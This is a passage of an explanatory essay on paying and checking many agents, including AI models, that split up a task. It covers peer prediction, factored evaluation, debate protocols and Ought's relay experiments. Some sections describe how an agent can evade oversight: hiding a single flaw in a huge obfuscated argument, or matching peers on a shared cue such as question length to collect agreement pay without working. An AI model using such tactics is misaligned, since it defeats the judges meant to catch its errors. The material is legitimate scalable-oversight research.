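Redundancy creates the opposite problem for marginal contribution, because the duplicate work that protects the result also reduces each agent's reward. Suppose agents settle a step by majority vote and each is right 90% of the time. With three voters, one agent's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which happens 18% of the time. With nine voters, it changes the outcome only if the other eight split evenly, which happens less than 0.5% of the time. If agents are certain to be right whenever they work, a second agent on the same subtask adds nothing, so no payment for joint success can make both agents work.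 *Multi-Agent Contracts* excludes this case.

The low reward is accurate in one respect, because a ninth careful vote adds very little to eight others. But all nine voters have the same reason to be less careful. If they all let their reliability slip to 60%, the other eight split evenly 23% of the time, which makes care worthwhile again. Carelessness among voters therefore eventually gives each of them more reason to be careful, whereas in a chain it leads to more carelessness. Still, a coordinator who planned on nine careful voters may end up with nine fairly careless ones.

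Shapley payments give the voters a stronger reason to be right, but they also reward useless copies. Suppose two agents have each solved the same subtask, and one of them submits her answer again under a second name. The coordinator sees three agents and pays each a third, so she gets two thirds of the payment instead of half for the same work.

Both methods depend on what the result would have been with some agents missing. In a single layer of workers, the coordinator can sometimes find this by recombining the answers without one of them. In a relay, every later agent built on the missing agent's notes, so the coordinator would have to redo all the work after that point. An exact Shapley value for 20 agents requires the result for each of more than a million groups, so people usually estimate it from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join.

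### Speed and quality

Time limits give agents another way to benefit at the coordinator's expense. An agent paid a flat fee per subtask doubles her hourly income by finishing in five minutes instead of ten, while an agent paid by the hour earns more by taking longer. The coordinator might add a bonus to the hourly fee for finishing early, but the bonus can do more harm than the delay.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a contractor remodelling a house to show why rewarding only the measurable part of a job can make the result worse. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail. For a fixed fee, she is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how she divides her attention, so she does as the owner asks. Once the owner adds a bonus for punctuality,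 however small, every minute of unmeasured care costs her money and she stops providing it. If the job is worthless without that care, the best bonus is zero, even though punctuality matters and is easy to measure.

Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why penalties or bonuses for timely completion are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design, which would void such clauses. The model also depends on agents doing some good work without extra pay, which may be true of a contractor who takes pride in her work but not of an agent that cares only about its score.

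Less extreme versions of the model still favour weak bonuses. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two ways to encourage quality. The payer can reward it directly, even with a poor measure, or can reduce the reward for quantity so that the agent gives up less by taking care. If quality is essential and competes with quantity for the agent's time, the two rewards have to be equally strong, and both have to be weak if the measure of quality is poor. A coordinator who can check only a few answers should therefore be wary of rewarding speed heavily.

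All-or-nothing deadlines also distort effort. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far behind near the end of the month, or has already reached the target, she may push sales into the next month. A time limit after which a subtask earns nothing creates a similar jump in pay. An agent with 20 seconds left will submit whatever she has, and one who finishes early gains nothing by checking her answer unless its quality affects her pay.

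The coordinator can also reduce the conflict by deciding who does what. Holmström and Milgrom find that easily measured tasks should go to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, even if the two are equally able. The coordinator can then give the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. They also find that just one agent should be responsible for each task, which is hard to reconcile with voting.

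### Agents who know their own speeds

Nisan and Ronen consider a coordinator who, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't know how long subtasks take and has to ask the agents. Each of n agents knows how many minutes she would need for each subtask, and these times can vary across both agents and subtasks. To finish the whole job as early as possible, the coordinator wants to minimize the busiest agent's total time. Agents dislike work, so they may try to avoid it by claiming to be slow.

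Nisan and Ronen solve this by holding a separate auction for each subtask. The agent who reports the shortest time gets the subtask and is paid for the second-shortest reported time. Suppose a minute of work costs each agent $1, and Ann needs six minutes for a subtask, Ben eight and Cat eleven. Ann gets the subtask and receives $8, for a profit of $2. If she reports seven minutes, nothing changes, because her pay depends on Ben's report. If she reports nine, she loses the job and the profit. If Ben reports five to win it, he receives $6 for work that costs him $8. Reporting the true time is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, and a rule with this property is called truthful.

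The rule minimises the total amount of work, but it can overload one agent. Suppose ten agents have ten subtasks to divide, and Ann needs 9.9 minutes for each while everyone else needs ten. Ann wins all ten auctions and finishes after 99 minutes, whereas giving each agent one subtask would have taken ten minutes.

It can't get much worse than that, because the rule never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule. Let W be the total minutes of work when the fastest agent does each subtask. Under the auction, even an agent who wins every subtask finishes within W minutes. No schedule can finish in less than W/n minutes, because at least W minutes of work must be spread over n agents.

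A factor of n is a weak guarantee. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no truthful rule could do better, but they could prove only that none achieves a factor below two. Over the next two decades, other researchers raised this lower bound to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to one that grows with the square root of n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proved the conjecture for deterministic rules, which make no random choices. The limit holds even with unlimited computing power, because it comes from the requirement that truthful reporting be in each agent's interest.

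In their proof, Christodoulou and colleagues look for a situation in which any such rule has to overload an agent. Truthfulness implies that, with everything else fixed, an agent gets a subtask if her reported time is below some cutoff and loses it if her time is above. They consider one central agent and n − 1 others. Each of the others has one subtask that takes her z minutes and that only she or the central agent can do in a reasonable time. They show that a large enough collection of such subtasks always contains a set for which the central agent's cutoffs add up to about (n − 1)z, and for which she gets every subtask if her times are just below the cutoffs. If she also has a subtask of z minutes that only she can do, she finishes after about nz minutes, whereas everyone would have finished after z minutes if the others had each done their own subtask.

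This is a worst case, and more favourable assumptions improve the guarantee considerably. If each agent has a single speed for every subtask, a truthful rule can find the best schedule. If each agent's time on each subtask is one of two known values, a truthful rule can stay within a factor of two of the best schedule. For agents with unrestricted times, Christodoulou and colleagues cite a randomised rule with a factor of (n + 5)/2, under which honesty is best for each agent on average. For ten agents, that lowers the guaranteed factor from 10 to 7.5.

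The limit does not apply if the coordinator pays after the work is done, when the actual times are known. Nisan and Ronen's second rule chooses the schedule that would finish earliest if the reports were true. It then pays each agent for the time she actually spends, plus a bonus. One version of the bonus is her marginal contribution, which is the best finish time without her minus the finish time with her, calculated from her actual times and the others' reported times.

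In their example, one agent needs 10, 30 and 45 minutes for three subtasks, and another needs 100, 60 and 100. The auction gives all three to the first agent, who takes 85 minutes. The second rule gives her the first and third subtasks and the other agent the second, so the job takes 60 minutes. Without her it would have taken 260, so her bonus is the difference, 200. If she falsely claims to need 200 minutes for the third subtask, the other agent gets it, the job takes 100 minutes, and her bonus falls to 160. Her bonus also falls to 160 if she spends 100 minutes on her two subtasks instead of 55, although she still gets paid for the extra time.

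With this rule, each agent does best by reporting honestly and working at full speed, and the job finishes as early as possible. In theory, the bonuses can be tiny, as long as an earlier finish always earns more. But the coordinator has to find the best schedule, which can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many subtasks. Nisan and Ronen show that using a merely good schedule removes the incentive to be honest.

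The model also assumes that no agent can finish a subtask faster than her true minimum. This assumption is reasonable for a computer running a fixed program, but an agent answering a question can submit a guess after ten seconds. Unless someone checks the guess, the rule treats her as the fastest agent on the team and pays her a bonus for it.

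## Theory: rewarding each agent when no one can check the answer

A coordinator who knows the right answer can catch an agent that guesses, but finding that answer may take as long as doing the subtask. For a question like whether to have eye surgery, she may have nowhere to look it up. She can still reward careful work if she has something to compare it with, such as the result of an occasional check or other agents' answers.

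### Spot checks

Suppose the coordinator can verify only one answer in ten, chosen at random, and an agent gets a bonus for every answer unless a check shows that it is wrong. Taking care costs the agent $1 and raises her accuracy from 60% to 95%. A careful agent loses the bonus 0.5% of the time (a tenth of 5%), and a careless one loses it 4% of the time (a tenth of 40%). Care therefore raises her chance of keeping the bonus by 3.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed $1/0.035, or about $28.57.

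This is expensive because the agent also collects the bonus for the nine answers in ten that nobody checks, so the coordinator pays $28.43 per answer on average. She could instead pay only when she has checked an answer and found it right. Being careful would still raise the agent's chance of getting the bonus by 3.5 percentage points, so the bonus would still be $28.57, but a careful agent would collect it only 9.5% of the time. The average cost would fall to $2.71, the same as if the coordinator checked every answer and paid $2.86 for each right one.

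By the same arithmetic, the coordinator could check one answer in a thousand and offer $2,857. But Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, notes that such payments grow without limit as monitoring becomes rarer, which makes them impractical and very sensitive to how agents feel about risk. If she can offer at most $10, she has to check 29% of the answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call random checking "very wasteful of effort" at the scale of crowd work, though they leave out the formal argument.

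The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right about a yes-or-no question with probability r, and her errors are independent of the agent's, the advantage of taking care is multiplied by 2r − 1. If she is right 80% of the time, the necessary bonus rises from $28.57 to $47.62. She doesn't have to be an authority for this formula to hold, so another agent could do the checking.

### Paying for agreement

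The simplest way to use agents as checkers is to give two of them the same question and pay both a bonus if their answers match. If one agent is careful and 95% accurate, the other matches its answer 90.5% of the time by being careful too, and 59% of the time otherwise. A bonus of $3.17 is enough to make care worthwhile, and the coordinator pays each agent an average of $2.87. That is only slightly more than the $2.71 the coordinator would pay in bonuses if it could check every answer itself.

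Some organisations reward agreement. Azrieli mentions Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where employers can choose to pay only for matching answers. In a 2013 pilot at the US National Science Foundation, researchers applying for grants ranked one another's proposals, and the closer a researcher's ranking was to the overall one, the better for her own proposal.

In Azrieli's model, there are two possible truths, experts err independently, and the coordinator can't fine them. The cheapest contract for any given level of effort pays only when all the experts report the same thing. With three careful agents in the example above, the average cost per agent falls to $2.72. But if one agent makes an unlucky mistake, nobody is paid, much as when one agent slacks under Holmström's contract for teams.

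He also finds that it is better to buy a lot of effort from a few experts than a little from many. Leaving cost aside, two experts with accuracies of 87.5% and 62.5% are more useful than two with 75% each, who are more useful than three with 66.7% each. If the two possible answers are equally likely, a coordinator who makes the best use of the reports is right 87.5% of the time with the first group, 75% with the second and 74.1% with the third. So voting among many agents is a poor use of a fixed amount of effort if each could become more accurate by working harder.

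The obvious flaw in agreement pay is that both agents can answer "yes" to everything, match every time and save the dollar. Azrieli acknowledges this, but argues that agents who can't communicate have to guess which answer the others will choose, so when neither answer stands out, doing the work gives them a way to match. That is plausible if the choice is between black and white, but less so if the question is whether a photo is acceptable, because "yes" is the natural default. Copies of one AI model may well share a default without communicating.

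The problem is worse when one answer is rare. Suppose 99% of photos are acceptable. An agent who approves every photo without looking matches a careful colleague 94.1% of the time, while a careful agent matches that colleague only 90.5% of the time. Each careful agent would therefore earn more by approving everything, even if everyone else stayed careful. An agent who looked and judged a photo bad would also earn more by approving it, since her colleague probably did.

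### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Peer prediction scores an agent's answer by comparing it with other agents' answers, and is meant to reward honesty. In early versions, everyone giving the same answer every time was also an equilibrium, and it could score higher than honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove that advantage by having each agent answer several questions and subtracting the agreement expected from how often each agent gives each answer.

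To score Ann's answer to a yes-or-no question, the coordinator picks a colleague, Ben, who answered the same question. Ann gains a point if they agree. The coordinator then compares Ann's answer to a second question with Ben's answer to a third, and Ann loses a point if those agree. The correct answers to these two questions are independent, so Ann and Ben's chance of agreeing there depends only on how often each of them says "yes".

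Suppose the true answer is "yes" for half the questions, and both agents are right 90% of the time. On a shared question, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. On different questions, they agree 50% of the time. Ann's average score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If both always say "yes", they agree on everything and score 1 − 1 = 0.

| What both agents do | Score for plain agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh's score |
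|---|---|---|
| Take care and answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Always say "yes" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0 |
| Take care, then give the opposite answer | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Say "yes" to the longer half of the questions | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is stable for everyone to work and answer honestly, and that no other stable outcome pays more, as long as the questions look alike until an agent starts working on them. Reversing every answer pays equally well, but they consider it unnatural and risky. It is also stable for nobody to work, since an agent earns nothing by working when all the others answer at random.

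A few trustworthy agents can break that last deadlock. If there is any chance that Ben is one of them, Ann gains something by working, and the coordinator doesn't need to know which agents are trustworthy. But the gain may be tiny. If one colleague in a hundred is trustworthy and the rest are guessing, Ann's work raises her average score by 0.0032. The coordinator would have to pay over $312 per point to make a dollar's worth of effort worthwhile. Once everyone was working, the coordinator would be paying $100 per answer. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on the payment per point.

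Rare cases are expensive here too. For accuracies p and q, and a share h of questions whose true answer is "yes", Ann's average score is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h)

With 90% accuracy, it falls from 0.32 when h is one half to about 0.013 when h is 99%. The coordinator then has to pay $79 per point instead of $3.13 to cover a dollar of effort. Scores can also be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every score if agents can't pay fines, but here that would cost another $79 per answer.

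The last row of the table is the most worrying. Agents who base their answers on the length of the question always match on shared questions and match only half the time on different ones, so they score more than honest agents without doing any work. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that agents don't know who their colleagues are and that an agent who makes no effort can only answer at random. But agents can coordinate on a cue without meeting if it is obvious to all of them.

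Shared bias has the same effect, even when no one intends to cheat. Suppose most agents mistake sarcasm for abuse 90% of the time. An agent who judges sarcastic messages correctly 90% of the time agrees with her colleagues on only 18% of them, and her average score on those messages is −0.32. She would earn more by copying their mistake. Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models, where shared bias may be a serious problem because the models tested on Colombian law usually made the same mistakes.

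### How much of this economics covers

Christiano has said he knew of no work in economics on cases without external ground truth, except negative results that justify making a different assumption. Economists usually assume that the truth eventually comes out, perhaps only in part or at some cost, and ask how to structure pay around it. He thought that working institutions nearly always have a trusted expert, a trusted person who can follow an expert's reasoning once someone explains it, or a way to see what works in the long run. He knew of none that do well without at least one of these.

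Taken literally, the remark is too strong. In Azrieli's model, the coordinator never learns the truth and still gets the experts to work. But the model assumes that there is a truth, that every expert can get closer to it by trying harder, and that their errors are independent. The other experts' reports then serve as a noisy substitute for the truth. If one expert knows something that none of the others could discover, their reports can't confirm it, and she may earn more by keeping it to herself. Contract theory therefore covers answers that the coordinator can't verify only when several agents can each find the answer on their own. That excludes the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which a single AI system understands a question better than anyone who could check its answer.

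### Judging an answer through smaller questions

Factored evaluation builds on one of Christiano's conditions, that a trusted person can follow an expert's reasoning, but each judge has to follow only a piece of that reasoning. A judge who can't choose between two answers asks subquestions. Other experts compete to answer them, and other judges choose between those experts' answers in the same way.

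The question about Reddit posts is at the lowest level of Ought's eye-surgery example, and a judge can settle it by reading the posts. One expert lists appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and the other lists fraud and cancer risk. The judge needs no medical knowledge and doesn't have to know that anyone is considering surgery.

One level up, two experts say which factors the patient should consider. One answer starts with fraud and mutations, the other with appearance and effectiveness. The judge can't tell which answer is better by reading them, so she asks what the Reddit posts discuss and what the most recent clinical trial mentions, and receives the winning answer to each question. Then she rewards the expert whose list fits that evidence better.

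At the top, the judge has to choose between the experts for and against surgery. She asks which factors matter, how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, and what the patient should decide given the comparison. She uses the winning answers to determine which expert to reward.

The incentives work from the bottom up. The experts on the Reddit posts gain by being accurate, because their judge can read the posts. The judge one level up therefore gets an accurate list, so the experts she is judging gain by naming the right factors. The top judge can then reward the better recommendation. An expert who expects this has no reason to give a recommendation that merely sounds good. When the experts are AI models, the scheme is equivalent to the version of iterated amplification that trains a model by reward.

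The scheme can still work if judges occasionally make mistakes. Suppose a judge at the bottom picks the better answer 95% of the time. Each judge higher up relies on two answers from the level below, and she picks correctly 90% of the time if both are right and half the time otherwise. Judges one level up reward the better answer 86% of the time, and judges two levels up 80% of the time. If an expert could turn the worse answer into the better one with a dollar's worth of effort, the reward has to be $1.11 at the bottom, $1.39 one level up and $1.69 two levels up to make that effort worthwhile.

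Judges also need a reason to be careful. The coordinator could treat a judge's choice as another answer and have someone else assess it, or spot-check a few choices. Ought tested factored evaluation with people. The main theoretical objection to it, which applies even when every judge is careful, is that experts can make their mistakes hard to find.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

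Their recipe for defending a false claim F is to choose some statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then assert that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those assertions is false, but nobody knows which. Defending each of them in the same way produces an argument with four parts, exactly one of which is false. After 20 rounds, the argument has about a million parts and still only one flaw. A judge who checks 1,000 parts at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

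Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. But a dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that both claims seem equally plausible. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody can work out. Barnes and Christiano don't think debate would fail on this example, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than the test. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

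Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. When someone challenges such an argument, the honest debater says that each step is almost certainly right, and the opponent says that there must be a flaw somewhere. The two sides would say the same things about a dishonest argument, so the judge can't tell from the exchange which kind it is. An expert's intuition can be hard to justify to a layperson, as when a physicist senses that one approach is needlessly messy because she has solved hundreds of problems.

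Under factored evaluation, a judge may ask an expert for the best argument for an answer, and the expert decides how to break that argument into steps. If he can hide one error among a million steps, almost every local check will find his work sound, which undermines his incentive to be honest. Iterated amplification has the same weakness if the model splits a question into subquestions that it can't answer, because nobody can tell a good tree of subquestions from a bad one without checking the whole tree.

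The earlier result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE doesn't help, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so each can point out unsupported passages in the other's. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

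### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, including the original claim. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability Bob got wrong and say whether his estimate was too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

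Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that his estimate was too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where it is true and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so she gets no advantage from using an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

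But Bob can give the same reply when Alice is honest. If all 100 subclaims are true, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim. After another split of the same kind, he may be off by only a hundredth of a point, and Alice gets very little reward for exposing errors that small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If all 100 subclaims have to be true, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. To deny that conclusion outright, Bob has to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some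 study, which gives Alice a much larger error to expose. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that what Alice gains by catching Bob late outweighs what she lost earlier.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she can get a positive average reward against any Bob. If she lies, some Bob can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. But an honest Alice can also lose if she has only an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this failure because they consider rejecting some true claims safer than accepting false ones.

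In their result, Bob needs only "slightly more" computation than Alice, but how much more depends heavily on the number of subclaims. If Alice splits each claim into q parts, the bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The bound is only an upper limit, and the proof treats q as a small constant, but it does little to show that Bob's work would stay manageable for arguments that cite a hundred studies at once.

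The guarantee against lying also holds only on average across questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each change to Alice, so that he can keep up. The first version of their paper had an error in the main theorem, caused by how they had defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it.

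### What the reply leaves unsolved

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the forum post that announced the work, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her earlier post. She had always thought that a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. The protocol still excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

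Later work has removed some of the other weaknesses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. He can either show that Alice's argument depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine further.

In their example, Alice claims that most of the papers in a field support her. If she says that two thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or fail to support her, so Bob can check one at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper could make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects to the argument instead.

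This spot check works because a false claim needs many errors to support it. With three levels of 99 papers and ρ = 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so 300 debates will expose it about 99% of the time. Checking the full tree would require looking at 970,299 items. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

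Li and colleagues also prove that better rules alone can't resolve Barnes's complaint. If the best way to break up a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any method that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw. If each claim splits into 100 subclaims that must all be true, three levels require about a million queries. A method that needs fewer would have to use some structure in how people judge, beyond the verdicts they give.

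Consistent mistakes by the human judges are a separate problem. Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice could steer the debate towards such claims, and Bob would lose whether he disagreed with the judges or copied their contradictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

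## Experiments with people who each see one piece

Most of the theory assumes that someone can divide a hard question and that strangers can work on the pieces. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tried this with people, first on programming problems and then on questions about album and film reviews.

### Ten-minute turns at programming

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work in a relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each programmer read the problem and whatever earlier programmers had left in a shared document, worked for ten minutes, and passed the code and notes to someone new. In all, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

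That is 12 hours of work per solution. Forty-eight hours is only 288 full turns, or about seven per problem, and one chain alone had 41 players, which leaves an average of little more than an hour for each of the other problems. Seven turns won't solve a problem that takes one person five hours, however well the players divide the work, so the results don't mean that the method fails nine times out of ten.

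Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote down a prediction that the relay would be more than 50 times slower than one person on a problem he thought would take about five hours alone. That would mean over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but he thought the fifth player might solve it by ignoring the first four, working out the answer from the problem statement and leaving later players to write the code.

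Something like that may have happened. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later passed on a second-hand story from a participant, who said that players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth wasn't sure how long the turns were. If the story is right, some of the four problems were solved because the relay was long enough to include a very good programmer, rather than because the work was divided.

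One player's account is more mixed. Sometimes this player could follow the work so far and add to it. At other times the document ran to ten pages, listed everything people had tried, and gave no clear next step. Reading it could take the full ten minutes, leaving no time for new work, as in the formula for catching up, or even for rewording the problem for the next person.

The player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. One problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. In such cases an earlier player had in effect acted as coordinator by writing a self-contained subtask.

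Finding a bug is much harder to pass from one player to the next. The 41-player chain spent almost seven hours on its problem and never found a one-line mistake in the code. A faulty line can look sensible to someone who doesn't know what the program is supposed to do, so a player often has to understand both the problem and the program to find it. Adding more players with ten minutes each doesn't give any one of them enough time to understand both.

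One reader suggested telling one player in every few to only tidy the notes, and players working on at least one problem had come up with the same idea themselves. The tidying has to start early because the tidier has to read the notes too.

Ought described the experiment as exploratory. It didn't rigorously compare the players with people working alone, for whom Ought had only estimated times. The players were inexperienced and averaged fewer than three turns each, which is very little time to learn how to leave good notes. One of the people behind the experiment later said he couldn't conclude much about factored cognition, because nobody could tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault. He did learn from it to start a plan by deciding what each part should hand back to whoever asked for it, so that the person doing that part knows what to produce.

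### Judging a review through 650 characters

In the same period, Ought had people answer reading questions from the SAT, a US university entrance exam, by splitting each one into subquestions. At the end of 2018, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but doubted that the experiments had reached the hardest part of the problem.

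Ought soon moved from generating answers towards evaluating them because the trees were so large. An expert can keep a tree small by answering whole branches, so that people work through only the most difficult ones. An adversary could choose which branches people work through, and would win if it found a place where the division of the question fails. This setup, in which one party supplies answers and another attacks them, is already close to factored evaluation, so Ought moved to that directly.

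In the games that followed in 2019, a judge had to answer a question such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge chose between the experts' answers to that question. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not misquote the review or misstate where a quotation came from.

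A limit of six questions per judge still allows a very large tree. If every judge used all six, three levels would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. In an extreme case Ought described, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for a tree with 42 subquestions, and after more than two months nobody had chosen an answer to the original question. That is about three assignments a day, so most of the two months was probably spent waiting for someone to take the next assignment.

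To get trees to finish, Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path through the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A three-level tree then needs three subquestions instead of 258. This version is much closer to debate and is just as vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, because the honest expert has to know which path leads to the lie.

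Ought acknowledged that it had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had hoped that clear rules and feedback would be enough for players to discover good ways of questioning the experts. The players invented tactics, but many depended on the rules of the game or on the way Pitchfork reviews are written, and would not help with a question about eye surgery. Both staff and players struggled to find good general strategies. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on them for long stretches, ideally people who knew some probability and logic.

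The slow trees can't have helped, since a player can't tell whether a question was good until the judge who asked it has made a choice. If the tree is never finished, a judge at the bottom may never find out what her answer was for.

The games produced four fairly different strategies. One was to split each expert's answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. Another was to ask the experts for probabilities and for the parts of each answer most likely to mislead. A third was to ask them what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then follow it, which makes sense only because another judge first checks the experts' advice about the procedure. The fourth was to have the experts set out a complete argument in a standard format first, then check it. Ought thought that none of these was sufficient alone. It decided to have its own staff design strategies and test them on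 trees with a single layer before trying deeper ones. Since even skilled players made avoidable mistakes, it also began to consider settling subtasks by vote.

### A Stack Overflow for factored cognition

A larger crowd would at least have shortened the wait. A LessWrong writer with the username rmoehn estimated what it would take to build a site with enough users to answer any question within three hours, at any time of day. Using the programming site Stack Overflow as a model, he calculated that the site would need between 600 and 36,000 users if each question took 15 to 300 pieces of work. A team of two to five people might build it in five to fifteen months, then spend another one to 22 months attracting enough users. He called these estimates sloppy.

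The numbers are so high partly because people who work on several pieces of the same question begin to guess what the question is. The writer assumed that one user could work on between 10% and 70% of the pieces before this happened. In an experiment on factored cognition, a worker who has picked up too much context can no longer work on that question, so the organiser has to find another. This differs from an ordinary company, which wants its workers to pick up context.

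Ought replied that scaling up at any point so far would have been a mistake, because it was still changing the experiments from week to week. It preferred small groups of people who knew the research and could say what was wrong with the setup. Ought's experience with its own software supports this view. It had built a web app called Mosaic around factored generation, and had to start replacing it within months of switching to evaluation.

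A reader raised a more basic doubt about the proposal, asking why dividing a question should be any easier than answering it. Ought's example question about supersymmetry takes six or more years of training in mathematics and physics even to understand. In academic research, a few closely supervised students may each take a subproblem, but the reader had seen a large group of students used only once, after somebody had already divided the problem well. The proposal's author thought that someone who knew the subject could write a list of useful subquestions, but worried that turning a big question into short ones would lose too much information.

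### Arguments judged one step at a time

In its 2020 experiment on film reviews, Ought had experts write the whole argument in advance, so there was no waiting and judges didn't need to think of good questions. One expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. That expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

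The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only a claim, with no evidence, did no better than chance. In a separate test that made them guess true or false, they got 20 out of 51 right.

An argument passed only if every step did, so Ought needed a rule for combining several judges' opinions of a step. It ranked the opinions from lowest to highest and accepted the step if the one at a chosen position was above a chosen threshold. In the table of results, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

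| What the judges saw, and the rule | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, best rule | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations, best rule | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, best rule | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, middle opinion above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With subclaims, the best rule accepted ten true claims and one false one, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Rejecting everything would have given an accuracy of 51%. Ought picked the rule after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with a precision above 80%, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works. With the middle opinion and a threshold of 75%, accuracy dropped to 55%.

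The best rule took almost the lowest opinion of each step and required only that it be above 23%, so one very doubtful judge could cause an argument to be rejected. This worked better than taking the middle opinion because the judges disagreed widely and were too ready to believe what they read. They gave most steps more than a 50% chance even when the claim was false, so the rare doubtful opinion was worth taking seriously.

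The experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument further makes judges more accurate. The gap between 0.65 and 0.69 is small for a sample of about 50 arguments, and Ought says its results don't establish a difference. The judges who weighed subclaims could also read more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited an argument of this size, so the method may do worse on claims that weren't chosen to suit it.

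### Evidence scattered through a text

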